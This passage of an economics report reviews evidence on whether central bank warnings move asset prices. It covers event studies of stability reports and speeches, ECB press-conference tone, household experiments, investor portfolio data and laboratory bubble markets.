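The table breaks these averages down by tone. It gives the average abnormal return in percent after 25 trading days, without reversing any signs.

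| Statements | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | −0.28 | +0.69 | +2.18 |
| Reports before the crisis | −1.06 | +0.77 | +2.73 |
| Reports during the crisis | +0.65 | +0.47 | −0.32 |
| All speeches and interviews | +0.04 | −0.42 | +2.02 |
| Speeches before the crisis | −0.10 | −0.88 | +0.84 |
| Speeches during the crisis | +0.29 | +0.10 | +3.58 |

The speeches that moved prices during the crisis were reassuring ones. Pessimistic speeches had almost no average effect in either period.

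Even the effect of the reassuring speeches depends heavily on the model of normal returns. Governors tended to speak after shares had fallen, and the model, which accounts for the recent trend, predicted further falls. Shares did fall after the average speech, but by less than predicted, and the study attributes the difference to the speech. If the model overestimates how long falls continue, some of that difference is not an effect of the speech.

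### Why pessimistic reports seemed to have no effect

Born and colleagues emphasised this asymmetry in the version they published in the *Economic Journal* in 2014. They found that optimistic reports led to significant and possibly lasting gains in share prices, but found no such effect for pessimistic reports. In the 2011 figures, optimistic reports account for nearly nine-tenths of the average effect after 25 days.

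This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to cool a market with words. It also suggests that central banks' reports may have done some harm before the crisis. The reports became steadily more optimistic after 2000 and were most optimistic in early 2006, shortly before American house prices peaked. If optimistic reports raise bank share prices, central banks were helping to push up the shares of banks that would soon need rescuing. Born and colleagues view this pattern more favourably, because the reports' tone began to worsen more than a year before the crisis.

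The asymmetry may arise partly because pessimistic reports contained little that was new to investors. Financial shares had been about a third more volatile over the 60 trading days before a pessimistic report than before an optimistic one. If a central bank turns gloomy because investors are already nervous, prices will reflect much of the bad news before the report comes out.

The study may also have been too small to detect a modest fall. About 120 reports counted as pessimistic. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 percent a day, their standard deviation over 25 days is 7.5 percent, and the standard error of an average over 120 reports is about 0.7 percentage points (7.5/√120). A true fall of 1 percent would then usually not be statistically significant. Before the crisis, prices fell after 61 percent of pessimistic reports, significantly more than half, but the average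 fall of 1.06 percent was not significantly different from zero.

The result also depends on what the pessimistic reports are compared with. After 60 trading days, the average abnormal return was +2.87 percent for optimistic reports, +2.66 percent for neutral ones and +0.62 percent for pessimistic ones. A neutral report should not raise prices, so the model's predicted returns were probably too low in these years. Compared with neutral reports, optimistic ones raised returns by only 0.2 percentage points and pessimistic ones lowered them by 2 points, which reverses the asymmetry. After 25 days, optimistic reports raised returns by 1.5 points and pessimistic ones lowered them by 1 point. These differences are rough, and the researchers did not test them, but they make it hard to conclude that investors ignore bad news from central banks.

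### Warnings in a rising market

An earlier version of the study, *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2010), comes closer to the question of bubbles. It examines pessimistic statements made after share prices had risen over the previous 20 trading days, and describes them as leaning against a boom.

Pessimistic reports issued while prices were rising were 17 percentage points less likely than other pessimistic reports to be followed by negative abnormal returns over the next 25 days. The gap was 15 points for speeches and interviews. Warnings therefore worked worst when prices were rising, which is when people usually warn of a bubble.

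These warnings did calm the market by making it less volatile. Volatility was 23 percentage points more likely to fall after a pessimistic report in a rising market than after other pessimistic reports. For speeches, the difference was 20 points. The researchers concluded that central banks can influence markets even when they try to restrain a boom. But a central bank that thinks shares are overpriced gains little if they keep rising more smoothly, and lower volatility may encourage investors to borrow more. The 2011 version leaves this analysis out.

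A 20-day rise is also a very loose definition of a boom, since it would include many ordinary months. The result is still the best statistical evidence on warnings in rising markets, because it comes from comparing many such warnings with similar statements made at other times.

### How close these statements are to bubble warnings

Few of the statements said that assets were overpriced. To find speeches and interviews, the researchers searched a news database for governors' names together with terms such as "financial stability", "crisis", "fragile", "imbalances" and "banking system". The terms did not include "bubble" or "overvalued", so the search would have missed a speech or interview that said only that shares were too expensive. The 13 examples of speeches and interviews in the study's appendix concern weak banks, unstable markets and the spread of crises, and none is about share or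 house prices being too high.

Dividing the tone scores into thirds also means that a third of the reports count as pessimistic even if all of them were fairly optimistic. And counting words can misclassify a report, since an overview that described confident investors, strong profits and record prices in order to warn about them might well score as optimistic.

Bubbles often form outside banking, as they did in technology shares in the 1990s, so Born and colleagues repeated the analysis with each country's whole stock market. The effect of reports after 25 days was 1.16 percent, nearly the same as for financial shares, and the effect of speeches was 0.87 percent. The results therefore extend beyond banks, but they do not show how a warning about one industry would affect that industry's shares.

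To check whether tone only reflected earlier events, the researchers removed the part of each tone score that they could predict from the country, the quarter and recent market conditions. The average effect of reports then fell from 1.27 to 0.72 percent. Prices moved as expected in 53 percent of cases, no longer significantly more than half, and rose slightly after pessimistic reports. The researchers called the results remarkably robust, but much of the original effect may have come from conditions that investors could already see.

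The speeches are also not fully independent of one another. Of the 720 in the 2010 version, 382 date from 1998, 2008 and 2009, when much of the world was in crisis or recovering from one. The Fed alone accounts for 111.

#### Which channel?

If investors had taken the statements as hints about monetary policy, market interest rates should have moved. Born and colleagues found no systematic reaction in three-month rates or longer-term bond yields. They concluded that signalling played very little role and that the statements worked by coordinating investors' beliefs. But they count new information as part of coordination, so their test cannot show whether the statements told investors something new or only aligned their beliefs. A stability report might also signal other policies, such as stricter capital rules for banks, and their test would miss that.

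Isolated speeches by governors moved prices by 1.25 percent. Speeches by a governor who had spoken on the subject within the previous 60 days, or did so within the next 60, had no average effect on prices after 25 days and were followed by higher volatility. These results do not support the idea that repeating a message strengthens the coordination channel. But governors speak repeatedly when markets are in trouble, so the trouble may explain the difference better than the repetition does.

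### Tone at the European Central Bank

The timing of European Central Bank (ECB) press conferences makes it easier to separate investors' reactions to the president's statement from their reactions to the interest rate decision. From 1999 to 2021 the bank announced its decision at 13:45 and started its press conference at 14:30, so investors had 45 minutes to react to the decision before the president explained it. In *Does Central Bank Tone Move Asset Prices?*, Schmeling and Wagner (2024) measured the share of negative words in the opening statements of 241 press conferences from those years and found an average of about 2.5 percent.

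When the share of negative words rose or fell by one standard deviation from one conference to the next (about 11 words in a 1,500-word statement), an index of 50 large euro-area companies moved about 0.33 percent in the opposite direction that day. The effect remained after controlling for the interest rate decision and for market conditions before the meeting, and prices did not reverse over the next day. Share prices fell on average when the tone became more negative and rose when it became more positive, which gives more reason to think warnings affect investors than the asymmetric reaction to the stability reports does.

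The effect does not seem to come from expectations of cheaper borrowing, since a more positive tone went with higher interest rates. It also went with cheaper insurance against share price swings and a smaller gap between the yields on riskier and safer company bonds. Schmeling and Wagner infer that the president's tone changes how much extra return investors demand for taking risks. If so, a gloomy statement could lower share prices by making investors more cautious, even if their forecasts of companies' profits stayed the same. Schmeling and Wagner acknowledge that the tone may also reveal what the ECB knows about the economy, and that they cannot separate these explanations from their results.

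These statements are mainly about growth and inflation, and counting words is a poor way to measure the warnings in them. The word list treats "unemployment" and "crucial" as negative wherever they appear, so a sentence reporting that unemployment had fallen would make the tone look worse. ECB presidents mentioned a "disorderly correction" of global imbalances 36 times in these statements, but the study measures changes in tone, so a warning repeated at every conference affects the measure only the first time.

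Newer methods can take context into account. The ECB (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure the tone of financial texts: counting words from a list, using a language model trained on financial writing, and asking a general-purpose AI model to judge the text. The University of Liechtenstein's *Large Language Models, Central Bank Communication, and Financial Stability* describes a project that uses AI models to judge whether each of about 11,400 Fed speeches from 1993 to 2025 takes a tight or a loose stance on financial stability. The researchers then remove the part of these judgments that they could have predicted from earlier share returns, volatility and economic data. Born and colleagues tried to correct the same weakness.

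### Crises and policy decisions after the warnings

Financial stability reports may be more useful to policymakers than to investors. In *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports*, Correa, Garud and colleagues (2021) used a word list made for these reports to build an index of their tone in 30 countries between 2005 and 2017. When the index worsened by one percentage point, the probability of a banking crisis rose by 29 percentage points. Tone mostly followed developments in the banking sector.

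So gloomy reports contained useful information about the danger of a crisis, even though share prices responded weakly to them. But the tone tended to worsen just before crises began, which leaves little time to pass new mortgage rules or build up banks' capital. This finding cannot show whether the warnings did any good. If a report persuaded regulators to act and no crisis followed, it would count in these data as a false alarm.

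Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021), in *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, looked for such an effect by comparing 24 central banks. They found that stability reports did more to keep financial conditions from worsening when the central bank belonged to a committee of several authorities responsible for financial stability. These central banks also wrote more calmly after conditions deteriorated. The researchers suggest that a central bank with access to other tools has less reason to raise false alarms. This fits the evidence from Hong Kong, where the official who asked banks to lend less also supervised them. However, countries with such committees may also have better regulators, which would help limit the deterioration whatever the reports said.

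A warning might also signal a change in interest rates. *Fed communication on financial stability concerns and monetary policy decisions* (Istrefi, Odendahl and Sestieri, 2023) found that when Fed officials talked more, or more negatively, about financial stability in their speeches, the Fed tended to keep interest rates lower than its economic forecasts alone implied. An investor who sold shares after such a speech for fear of a rate increase would therefore usually have been wrong.

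Officials use the phrase "financial stability" both when they fear that prices are too high, which would call for higher interest rates, and when they fear that markets are collapsing, which would call for lower ones. The link with lower rates suggests that fear of a collapse had more influence on the Fed's decisions. This is consistent with Cieslak and Vissing-Jorgensen's finding that the Fed eased policy after share prices fell.

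## Experiments that show households a central bank warning

Financial shares barely moved after gloomy stability reports, but markets were often nervous before those reports came out, so it is hard to tell what effect the reports had. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group of people and not to others.

Both groups have lived through the same months in the market and have read the same news. Chance also spreads the anxious and the confident evenly between them, apart from small accidental differences. No model of normal returns is needed, because the people who did not see the warning show what the others would have said without it:

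effect = average answer with the warning − average answer without it

Random assignment also makes it easier to gather enough data. Suppose people's estimates of the chance of a financial crisis have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is then 25 × √(2/n) points. If a warning raises the average estimate by 3 points, the effect equals two standard errors when each group has about 560 people. A survey company can recruit that many in a few days, while 27 independent bubble warnings would take decades to collect.

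### How people responded to the warning

Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl (2021), in *Toothless tiger with claws?*, ran an experiment in which some households received a central bank warning. These households thought a financial crisis was more likely than the others did, and they wanted fewer risky assets. They also put a smaller share of their savings in riskier banks.

The researchers traced the lower demand for risky assets to a fall in the Sharpe ratio that people expected. This ratio measures how much extra return an investment offers for its risk:

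Sharpe ratio = (expected return − safe interest rate) / standard deviation of the return

Both parts of the ratio got worse. People who read the warning expected lower returns and saw more danger of large losses.

A standard model by the economist Robert Merton shows how much this should matter. In its simplest form, an investor should put the following share of their money into risky assets:

share = (expected return − safe interest rate) / (γ × variance of the return)

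Here γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. An investor with a γ of 4 might expect shares to return 7 percent a year with a standard deviation of 20 percent, while a safe deposit pays 2 percent. The Sharpe ratio is then 0.25, and the investor should hold 31 percent of the portfolio in shares. If a warning lowers the expected return to 6 percent and raises the standard deviation to 22 percent, the Sharpe ratio falls to 0.18 and the investor should hold only 21 percent in shares. Modest changes in belief should therefore lead people to sell about a third of their shares.

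These participants reacted to bad news, while the clearest reactions in the market data followed good news. Professional investors may already know most of what a stability report contains, while households may not. Beutel and Stockerl (2026) also found in a representative survey that households changed their portfolios only when they came to see a greater risk of extreme losses. If that holds generally, a warning can make households more cautious, but a later message that the danger has passed may not undo that caution.

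### Do people believe experts?

The experiment tested a message from a central bank, and other experts may be less persuasive. In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans*, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales (2013) asked a panel of prominent economists and a representative sample of Americans the same policy questions. The two groups' answers differed by 35 percentage points on average, and the gap was widest on the questions where economists agreed most. Telling people what the economists thought did little to change their answers.

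This does not contradict the central bank experiment. Sapienza and Zingales asked mostly for opinions on policy, which people may hold for political reasons, while few people have firm views on the probability of a banking crisis. But their result suggests that a warning backed only by the number of professors who signed it is unlikely to persuade people. Economists rarely agree on whether there is a bubble anyway, as the dispute over American house prices showed.

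The evidence in a warning can also mislead people. Academics generally take a high price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with company profits, as a sign that future returns will be low. Participants in an experiment by Beutel and Michael Weber responded to the ratio in the opposite way. People without academic training may think a high ratio means that the companies are doing well. A professor who warned that shares cost 40 times earnings could therefore make some listeners keener to buy.

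#### Does a warning make beliefs more accurate?

Many people already exaggerate the danger of a crash. In 26 years of American surveys covered by *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys*, individual and professional investors put the probability of a severe one-day crash far above its historical rate. They thought a crash was more likely after the financial press drew attention to bad market events, and even after earthquakes. The more people overestimate how often economic disasters happen, the more cautiously they invest, according to emlyon's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions*.

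For people like these, a warning in an ordinary year would push a mistaken belief further from the truth, and those who sold their shares would give up returns for no good reason. But after a steep rise in prices, even someone who thinks the chance of a crash is one in five may be too optimistic, because industries whose shares have doubled and far outrun the market have crashed within two years about half the time. A greater fear of crises is therefore an improvement only if the warning is well timed, and random assignment cannot show whether it was.

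### From beliefs to holdings

Participants in an experiment may want fewer risky assets but never sell any. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) could check what investors did because they matched a repeated survey of wealthy American investors with records of the same people's portfolios, trades and account log-ins.

Investors who expected higher returns held more shares, but the link was weak. For each extra percentage point of expected return over the next year, they held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. Merton's formula, with the numbers used above, implies 6.25 points (0.01/(4 × 0.04)). An investor with a $100,000 portfolio who became one point more pessimistic would sell $6,250 of shares according to the model, but about $700 according to the data.

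A stronger dislike of risk cannot explain the difference. The model would need a risk aversion (γ) of about 36 to produce a response of 0.7 points, and an investor that cautious would hold less than 4 percent in shares. Giglio and colleagues also ruled out measurement error in the survey answers as the main cause. The response varied with investors' wealth, confidence, attention and frequency of trading.

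By contrast, participants in Beutel and Weber's experiment adjusted their hypothetical portfolios to their beliefs about as strongly as the Merton model predicts. People seem to know what their beliefs imply when a researcher asks them to divide up a sum of money, but in their own accounts they also face taxes, fees, habits and the effort of logging in. Researchers who measure a warning's effect with hypothetical choices will therefore probably overstate how much people sell.

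Giglio and colleagues also found that changes in belief did not predict when investors traded. When investors did trade, their beliefs affected whether they bought or sold and how much. So a warning may take effect only when an investor has some other reason to trade, such as a bonus to invest. If a random fifth of investors trades each month, 20 percent will have had an occasion to act on a warning after one month and 74 percent after six (1 − 0.8⁶). An event study of the first few days would miss most of this response.

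A warning that a crash has become more likely should lead investors to move more money than a warning that markets may be volatile. Investors' portfolios were only weakly related to how much they thought returns would vary, and more closely related to the chance they gave to a very large fall in the market. Investors who thought such a fall more likely also expected lower returns, the same combination that the central bank's warning produced.

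#### A field experiment with real trades

In *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*, Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023) studied whether information changed what people did in their accounts. They asked customers of an online bank what usually happens after share prices rise or fall. Some customers believed in mean reversion, meaning that a fall tends to be followed by a recovery. The researchers told a random half of the participants that past returns had barely predicted later ones.

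The information had a lasting effect on customers' beliefs. Four months later, the Covid-19 pandemic caused share prices to fall sharply. Among customers who had believed in mean reversion, those who had received the information bought significantly fewer shares during the crash than those who had not. The purchase data come from the bank's records rather than from customers' stated intentions.

This is the best evidence that a few sentences in a survey can change real investments months later. But the customers received a fact about past returns, not a warning, and they already had accounts that made trading easy. The effect also appeared during a crash, when people who expected a recovery would otherwise have been buying. A warning that worked the same way might do little during a boom and then discourage people from buying once prices fell, which would make the fall steeper.

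The information was accurate, but acting on it did not make people richer. American shares were back at their February 2020 peak by August, and anyone who held back in March missed the recovery.

The effect of a central bank's warning may not last as long as that of a lesson about past returns. The lesson stays true whatever the market does next, but a warning becomes less convincing with every month that prices rise. Beutel and Stockerl found that people most readily recall their most recent and earliest experiences, and that these memories affect how likely they think extreme losses are. A year of good returns could therefore weaken the effect of an earlier warning.

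### Would households hear the warning?

In an experiment, everyone assigned to the warning receives it. Outside the experiment, a warning's average effect on the public is roughly its effect on the people who notice it multiplied by the share who do. If a warning raises the estimated chance of a crisis by 3 percentage points among households that notice it, but only one household in ten does, the average estimate rises by 0.3 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance in a survey of ordinary size.

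The Bundesbank's stability review of November 2021 shows that a warning may not reach many households. The bank estimated that German homes cost 10 to 30 percent more than fundamentals justified, at a time when nearly 90 percent of households expected prices to keep rising. According to *Financial Stability and Financial Education* (2021), a speech that Bundesbank vice-president Claudia Buch gave a week later, the financial press covered the review widely, but it made no tabloid headlines and was not prominent in the evening news. The parties forming Germany's new government had presented their coalition agreement the day before the review came out, and Covid infections were rising.

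Buch also noted that fewer than one German in five invested in the stock market, so most of those who missed a warning about shares would have had no shares to sell. A warning about house prices concerns far more people, since about 21 percent of German households had a mortgage and others were hoping to buy.

In *What should we say, when we talk about financial stability* (2025), Jansen, an economist at the Dutch central bank, expects central banks to have difficulty reaching the public about financial stability. Jansen cites an estimate that more than a quarter of Dutch households were quite comfortable not being well informed about monetary policy. In another Dutch survey, only 36 percent of respondents knew that financial stability was among the supervisor's responsibilities. Financial stability is also harder to explain than inflation because it has no single number or target.

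Research on inflation gives another reason for caution, because central bank messages change people's inflation expectations mainly in controlled experiments, and the effect outside them is uncertain. Jansen thinks central banks should talk to the public about financial stability mainly to account for their actions and build trust, rather than to change behaviour.

People also learn about the economy mostly through the media. Jung and Mongelli (2025), writing about the European Central Bank, say the public generally pays little attention to financial news. Newspapers cover markets most once prices are falling, so many households will hear of the danger too late to sell at a good price.

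### When everyone hears it at once

A participant who reads a warning alone does not know whether anyone else has seen it. The experiment can therefore show whether a warning informs people, but it mostly leaves out the coordination channel. In this respect, it may understate the effect of a famous speech.

Such an experiment may also overstate the effect of a warning, because the participants' decisions do not move prices. One household can sell a third of its shares at today's price, but if every household tries to, the price has to fall until other investors are willing to buy. The lower price makes shares a better investment, so some of the warned households would keep theirs. Measuring how far prices would fall requires a market in which participants trade with each other, and economists have built such markets in the laboratory.

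Different people may also draw different conclusions from the same warning. Beutel and Ehsan Azarmsa (2026) model a public authority that has private information about an asset and chooses how much of it to publish. Publishing everything is best only if investors form their beliefs in similar and nearly rational ways. Otherwise, a public statement can widen their disagreement and leave risk less evenly shared, so the authority may do better to stay silent. In one version of the model, where pessimists cannot bet on a fall in prices, publishing part of the information can be best.

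Their model also implies that warnings work better early in a boom, before the most excitable investors have become set in their views, but experts' evidence of overpricing is usually weakest at that stage. Dean Baker's 2002 warning about American house prices came early enough by this standard, and it looked wrong for four years.

### Warnings and bank deposits

A warning meant to discourage people from buying shares may also make them nervous about their bank. Some participants in Beutel and colleagues' experiment moved savings away from riskier banks, which was sensible because they had come to think a crisis was more likely. Small shifts of this kind are useful, because a bank that loses deposits when it takes more risk has a reason to take less.

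A warning is dangerous when many savers act on it at the same time. A bank with €10 billion in deposits and €1.5 billion in cash and assets it can sell immediately could easily pay out €500 million if a warning led savers to withdraw 5 percent. If they withdrew 20 percent, the bank would be €500 million short and would have to borrow or sell loans at a loss. Savers who had ignored the warning would then have a good reason to withdraw their money too. In September 2007, customers of Northern Rock queued to withdraw their money after learning that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency funding, although the news was meant to show that help was coming.

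Deposit insurance reduces this risk. The European Union guarantees deposits of up to €100,000 per person at each bank, so most savers have nothing to gain by moving their money. But insured savers may not know about the guarantee or may not want to wait to be repaid, and companies often hold far more than the limit.

Central bankers therefore have a reason to speak more gently about banks than about share or house prices, even when the two are connected. The Bundesbank dealt with this in 2021 by publishing its estimate of overpriced housing together with tests of the banks. The tests indicated that the banks could cope with a slower recovery than forecast, but might cut lending to protect their capital after a collapse in the economy and in asset prices.

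## Laboratory markets in which traders are told the price is too high

Traders in a laboratory market buy from and sell to one another for real money, so a warning that persuades some of them to sell changes what the others pay. Households that decide in a survey to hold fewer shares have no such effect on prices. The experimenter also sets the asset's payouts, so its fundamental value is known, which avoids the argument over growth forecasts that surrounds warnings about real shares.

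### The standard laboratory bubble

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the most common design. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* gathers results from 33 published articles and 25 working papers on markets of this kind.

In a typical version, nine traders start with some cash and a few shares and trade for 15 periods. At the end of each period every share pays its owner 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, each with equal probability, so the expected dividend is 24 cents. After the last dividend the share is worthless. This gives

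fundamental value = 24 cents × number of dividends still to come

or 360 cents in period 1, 336 cents in period 2 and 24 cents in period 15. A trader who pays more than this can expect a profit only by reselling. Even so, 14 of the 22 experiments reported in 1988 produced a bubble and a crash. Prices in these markets tend to start below value, keep climbing while the value falls, and collapse in the last few periods.

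Lack of information does not fully explain why traders overpay. Porter and Smith explain in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that the experimenters calculated the expected value of the remaining dividends before each period and told everyone. Bubbles were not significantly smaller when every dividend was certain, or when traders could bet on a fall in the price. They did shrink with experience. The price typically rose relative to value for 9.2 periods among newcomers, 5.5 among traders in their second market and 3.0 among those in their third, though the last figure comes from only three markets.

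Porter and Smith also describe markets with three insiders, graduate students who had read the 1988 paper and so knew how these bubbles rise and burst. They traded against six or nine people who had not read it. When the others had traded in such a market once before, and the insiders could bet on a fall in price, prices stayed close to value. When the others were newcomers, their buying overwhelmed the insiders, who by period 11 had sold as many shares as the rules allowed.

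### A warning on the trading screen

Those insiders could trade on what they knew but did not announce it. The worldwide fall in share prices after Greenspan's remark of February 2007 prompted Corgnet, Kujal and Porter (2010) to test announcements instead, in *The Effect of Reliability, Content and Timing of Public Announcements*. The traders were George Mason University students, who earned $34 on average. In periods 3, 7 and 12, each trader's screen displayed either "The price is too high" or "The price is too low".

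The researchers varied how they chose the message. For the preset message, traders knew only that someone had selected it before the session. For the random message, an experimenter chose it by rolling a die in front of the traders. For the market-based message, the computer compared the previous period's average price with the fundamental value and truthfully reported the result, and traders knew this rule. A baseline group saw no message. Each group of nine then traded in a second 15-period market under the same conditions.

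The table gives the duration and amplitude of the bubbles. Duration is the longest run of periods in which the price rose relative to value. Amplitude is the difference between the price's highest and lowest points relative to value, as a multiple of the initial 360 cents. The figures for second markets are derived from the researchers' regression estimates.

| Message | Duration, newcomers | Amplitude, newcomers | Duration, second market | Amplitude, second market |
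|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.33 | 1.26 | 8.00 | 0.93 |
| Preset, "too high" | 5.67 | 0.98 | 8.33 | 0.82 |
| Preset, "too low" | 10.67 | 1.30 | 8.33 | 1.21 |
| Random, "too high" | 11.67 | 1.17 | 11.00 | 0.81 |
| Random, "too low" | 11.33 | 1.14 | 9.67 | 1.26 |
| Market-based | 8.33 | 1.07 | 8.67 | 0.87 |

The preset warning cut the duration of bubbles almost in half among new traders and reduced the bubbles' amplitude from about 454 cents to 353. Prices rose in only two of eight periods in which this warning appeared, compared with seven of nine in the same periods of the markets without a message. The same warning had no significant effect when traders had watched a die roll select it.

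The message guaranteed to be true did less to restrain bubbles than the one an experimenter had chosen in advance, but it was seldom a warning. In all three newcomers' markets the price was still below value just before periods 3 and 7, so traders saw "too low" both times and "too high" only in period 12, shortly before the usual crash. The preset warning appeared in period 3 whatever the price, and it restrained the bubble. If prices in those markets also started below value, the warning was false when traders first saw it, and an honest expert could not have given it then.

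#### Three markets per treatment

Each row of the table is based on three groups of nine traders. Prices in a market result from everyone's trades, so the 27 traders count as only three observations. Six markets can be split into three warned and three unwarned in 20 ways, so even if every warned market had a smaller bubble than every unwarned one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

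Corgnet and colleagues report stronger significance, with p-values of 0.02 for amplitude and 0.04 for duration, but their regression relies on assumptions about how bubbles vary that can't be checked with three markets. They also compared five kinds of message on five measures of bubbles, and about one of those 25 comparisons should look significant by luck. The preset warning reduced all five measures, which makes luck a less likely explanation, although the measures partly record the same thing. They also pooled the markets with preset warnings and market-based messages and compared them with all the others, but this adds little because they chose which markets to pool after seeing where the effects were.

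#### Traders in their second market

The preset warning made no significant difference to traders who had already been through one market. They had smaller bubbles than newcomers with or without it.

Reassurance did affect the traders. When the screen showed "The price is too low", bubbles in second markets had about the same amplitude as those among newcomers, as if the traders had learned nothing. This happened even when a die had chosen the message, perhaps because the roll came before the first market and traders had stopped thinking about it. Central banks' optimistic stability reports before 2007 also moved share prices more clearly than their pessimistic ones did, at least by the researchers' main measure.

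### Did the warning inform traders or coordinate them?

Many traders already believed the price was too high without being warned. In separate sessions, Corgnet and colleagues asked newcomers for their own opinion, and 85 percent said so in period 7. Among traders in their second market, the share averaged 53 percent over the three periods in which the researchers asked. They conclude that a message works when it confirms what traders already suspect, which would explain why the warning lost its effect and the reassurance gained some.

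The warning also seems to have made confused traders more careful. Some newcomers offered to sell a share for less than they were offering to pay for one in the same period. The average newcomer did this in 3.7 of the 15 periods without a message and in 2.1 with the preset warning. But traders who had avoided this mistake in the first two periods, before any message appeared, reacted to the messages about twice as often as those who had made it. They presumably did not need help with the arithmetic, so they probably adjusted their offers because they expected other people to react, which is the coordination channel.

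A later experiment tested coordination directly by sending all traders the same message at the same predetermined time, without any new information. Prices were no closer to fundamental value than in markets without a message. The design differed from that of Corgnet and colleagues, who showed their message three times, starting early, and looked for smaller bubbles rather than a return to fundamental value.

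The two experiments are more consistent than they first appear. Everyone in the room also saw the message chosen by a die roll, and it did not help newcomers either. A shared announcement seems to need some authority before traders will coordinate on it. The preset warning had a little authority, since traders could suppose the experimenters knew from earlier sessions how prices would behave.

Traders do not easily create such a shared belief by talking among themselves. Luengo, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Communication in Asset Market Experiments*, ran 72 markets with 576 participants in China and let traders in half the markets use an open chat throughout trading. With 12 markets for each treatment, their study was much more likely to detect an effect than that of Corgnet and colleagues. Chat reduced mispricing only slightly, and only for the asset whose value was hardest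 to work out. In that treatment, traders in the most mispriced markets talked more about strategy than those in the least mispriced ones.

### News from experts in small and large markets

Students may treat a warning from an experimenter as a hint about how to behave. Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2021), in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, attributed their warning to unnamed experts and showed it to randomly chosen members of the same market.

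Their participants did not trade. They acted as advisers to pension funds, forecast the price for 50 periods, and earned money only for accuracy. A computer then set the price from their forecasts:

price = (average forecast of the next price + average dividend)/(1 + interest rate)

A small random amount is added in each period. With an interest rate of 5 percent and an average dividend of 3.30, the fundamental value is 3.30/0.05 = 66, as in this experiment. If everyone forecasts 150, however, the price becomes (150 + 3.30)/1.05 = 146, so a mistaken forecast that everyone shares nearly comes true.

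The experiment included 13 markets of 6 people and 6 markets of about 100, and the large markets linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Once the price exceeded three times the asset's value, each participant had a one-in-four chance in every period of reading "Experts say the stock market is overvalued". Bubbles were about as common in small markets as in large ones, and prices rose far enough to trigger the message in 11 markets.

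When the news first appeared in a market during the first bubble, participants who had not seen it raised their forecasts by 26.8 percent on average, while those who had seen it raised theirs by 7.7 percent. In the second bubble, the increases were 92.3 and 60.4 percent. The gap was similar in the third bubble, but with fewer markets left it was not statistically significant.

The warned participants expected prices to rise more slowly, not to fall. This was reasonable, because they earned nothing for knowing the true value and most of the others were still forecasting higher prices. The warning also reached too few people at a time to change the average forecast much. If a quarter of a market raises its forecasts by 7.7 percent and the rest by 26.8 percent, the average forecast rises by 22 percent.

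Even so, the bubbles may have ended sooner. Participants could not forecast more than 1,000, about 15 times the value, and the price came close to that limit in 4 of the 11 markets, compared with 16 of the 21 comparable markets in three earlier experiments without news. This comparison is weaker than the one between warned and unwarned participants because the earlier experiments differed in other ways, including group size. Some bubbles in those experiments also collapsed early without any news.

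### Adding an interest rate

None of these messages came with a threat. The contrast between Berlin, New York and Tokyo suggested that investors care about what follows a warning. Experimenters can test part of this idea by letting the interest rate respond to the price.

The pricing formula shows why the size of the response matters. Suppose the last price was 150 and participants forecast 180 on average. With an interest rate of 5 percent, the new price is 183.30/1.05 = 175. At 10 percent it is 167, so the price still rises and trend followers will expect another rise. At 25 percent it is 147, which is below the last price, so trend followers have a reason to forecast lower.

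Hennequin and Hommes (2024), in *Managing Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets with Monetary Policy*, tested weak and strong interest rate responses to bubbles in a forecasting market. Only the strong response prevented or deflated large bubbles. Telling participants about the rate changes and their purpose brought expectations closer together and made prices more stable. In another forecasting experiment, however, the interest rate policy was equally effective whether or not participants knew its aim, so the extra benefit of communication is uncertain.

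Weaker rate rises may also work. Sakamoto, Takasago and Kinari (2025), in *Monetary Policy and Trend-Following Behavior*, found that moderate adjustments significantly reduced bubbles, especially when the usual interest rate was low. They used simulations to separate the direct price reduction that the formula implies when the rate rises from the change in how participants forecast. With moderate rules, the change in forecasts mattered more. This is the nearest laboratory evidence for the signalling channel, though participants were responding to real rate changes, not to a speech hinting at them.

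Higher interest rates did not always curb bubbles. In *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Bubbles*, Galí, Giusti and Noussair (2021) created an asset that paid no dividend, so its only value was the chance to sell it to the next group of participants. Some markets had a fixed interest rate of 3 or 15 percent. In others the rate started at 9 percent and moved by 3 percentage points whenever the asset's price changed by more than 10 percent. Buyers could choose a safe bond instead, so in theory they should hold the asset only if they expect its price to rise at least as fast as the bond's interest rate. A higher rate therefore requires the bubble to grow faster. Galí and colleagues found that the bubble shrank in the period when the rate went up but grew faster in the next one.

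Shares in a profitable company are more like the asset in Hennequin and Hommes's experiment, because they are worth something even if nobody wants to resell them. A collectible or cryptocurrency that pays its owner nothing is closer to the asset Galí and colleagues created.

### How far do these traders resemble investors?

Porter and Smith report that small business owners, company managers and professional share dealers produced bubbles much like those of students. One of the largest bubbles in the early experiments came from a group of business people in Tucson, Arizona. But the evidence on these groups came from very few markets.

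*Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel, Huber and colleagues, 2020) provides much better evidence, from 116 markets with 412 professionals and 502 students. When cash was plentiful or new money flowed in, a quarter of the professionals' markets produced bubbles, which were fewer and smaller than the students'. Changes to the rules shifted prices in the same direction in both groups, but by less among professionals. Professionals also steadied prices when they traded alongside students.

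Weitzel and colleagues did not test warnings. If professionals respond to messages as they do to other changes, the preset warning would have a smaller effect on them than the effect in the table, perhaps closer to its effect on traders in their second market. It would work best on people who have recently started investing, and booms attract many of them.

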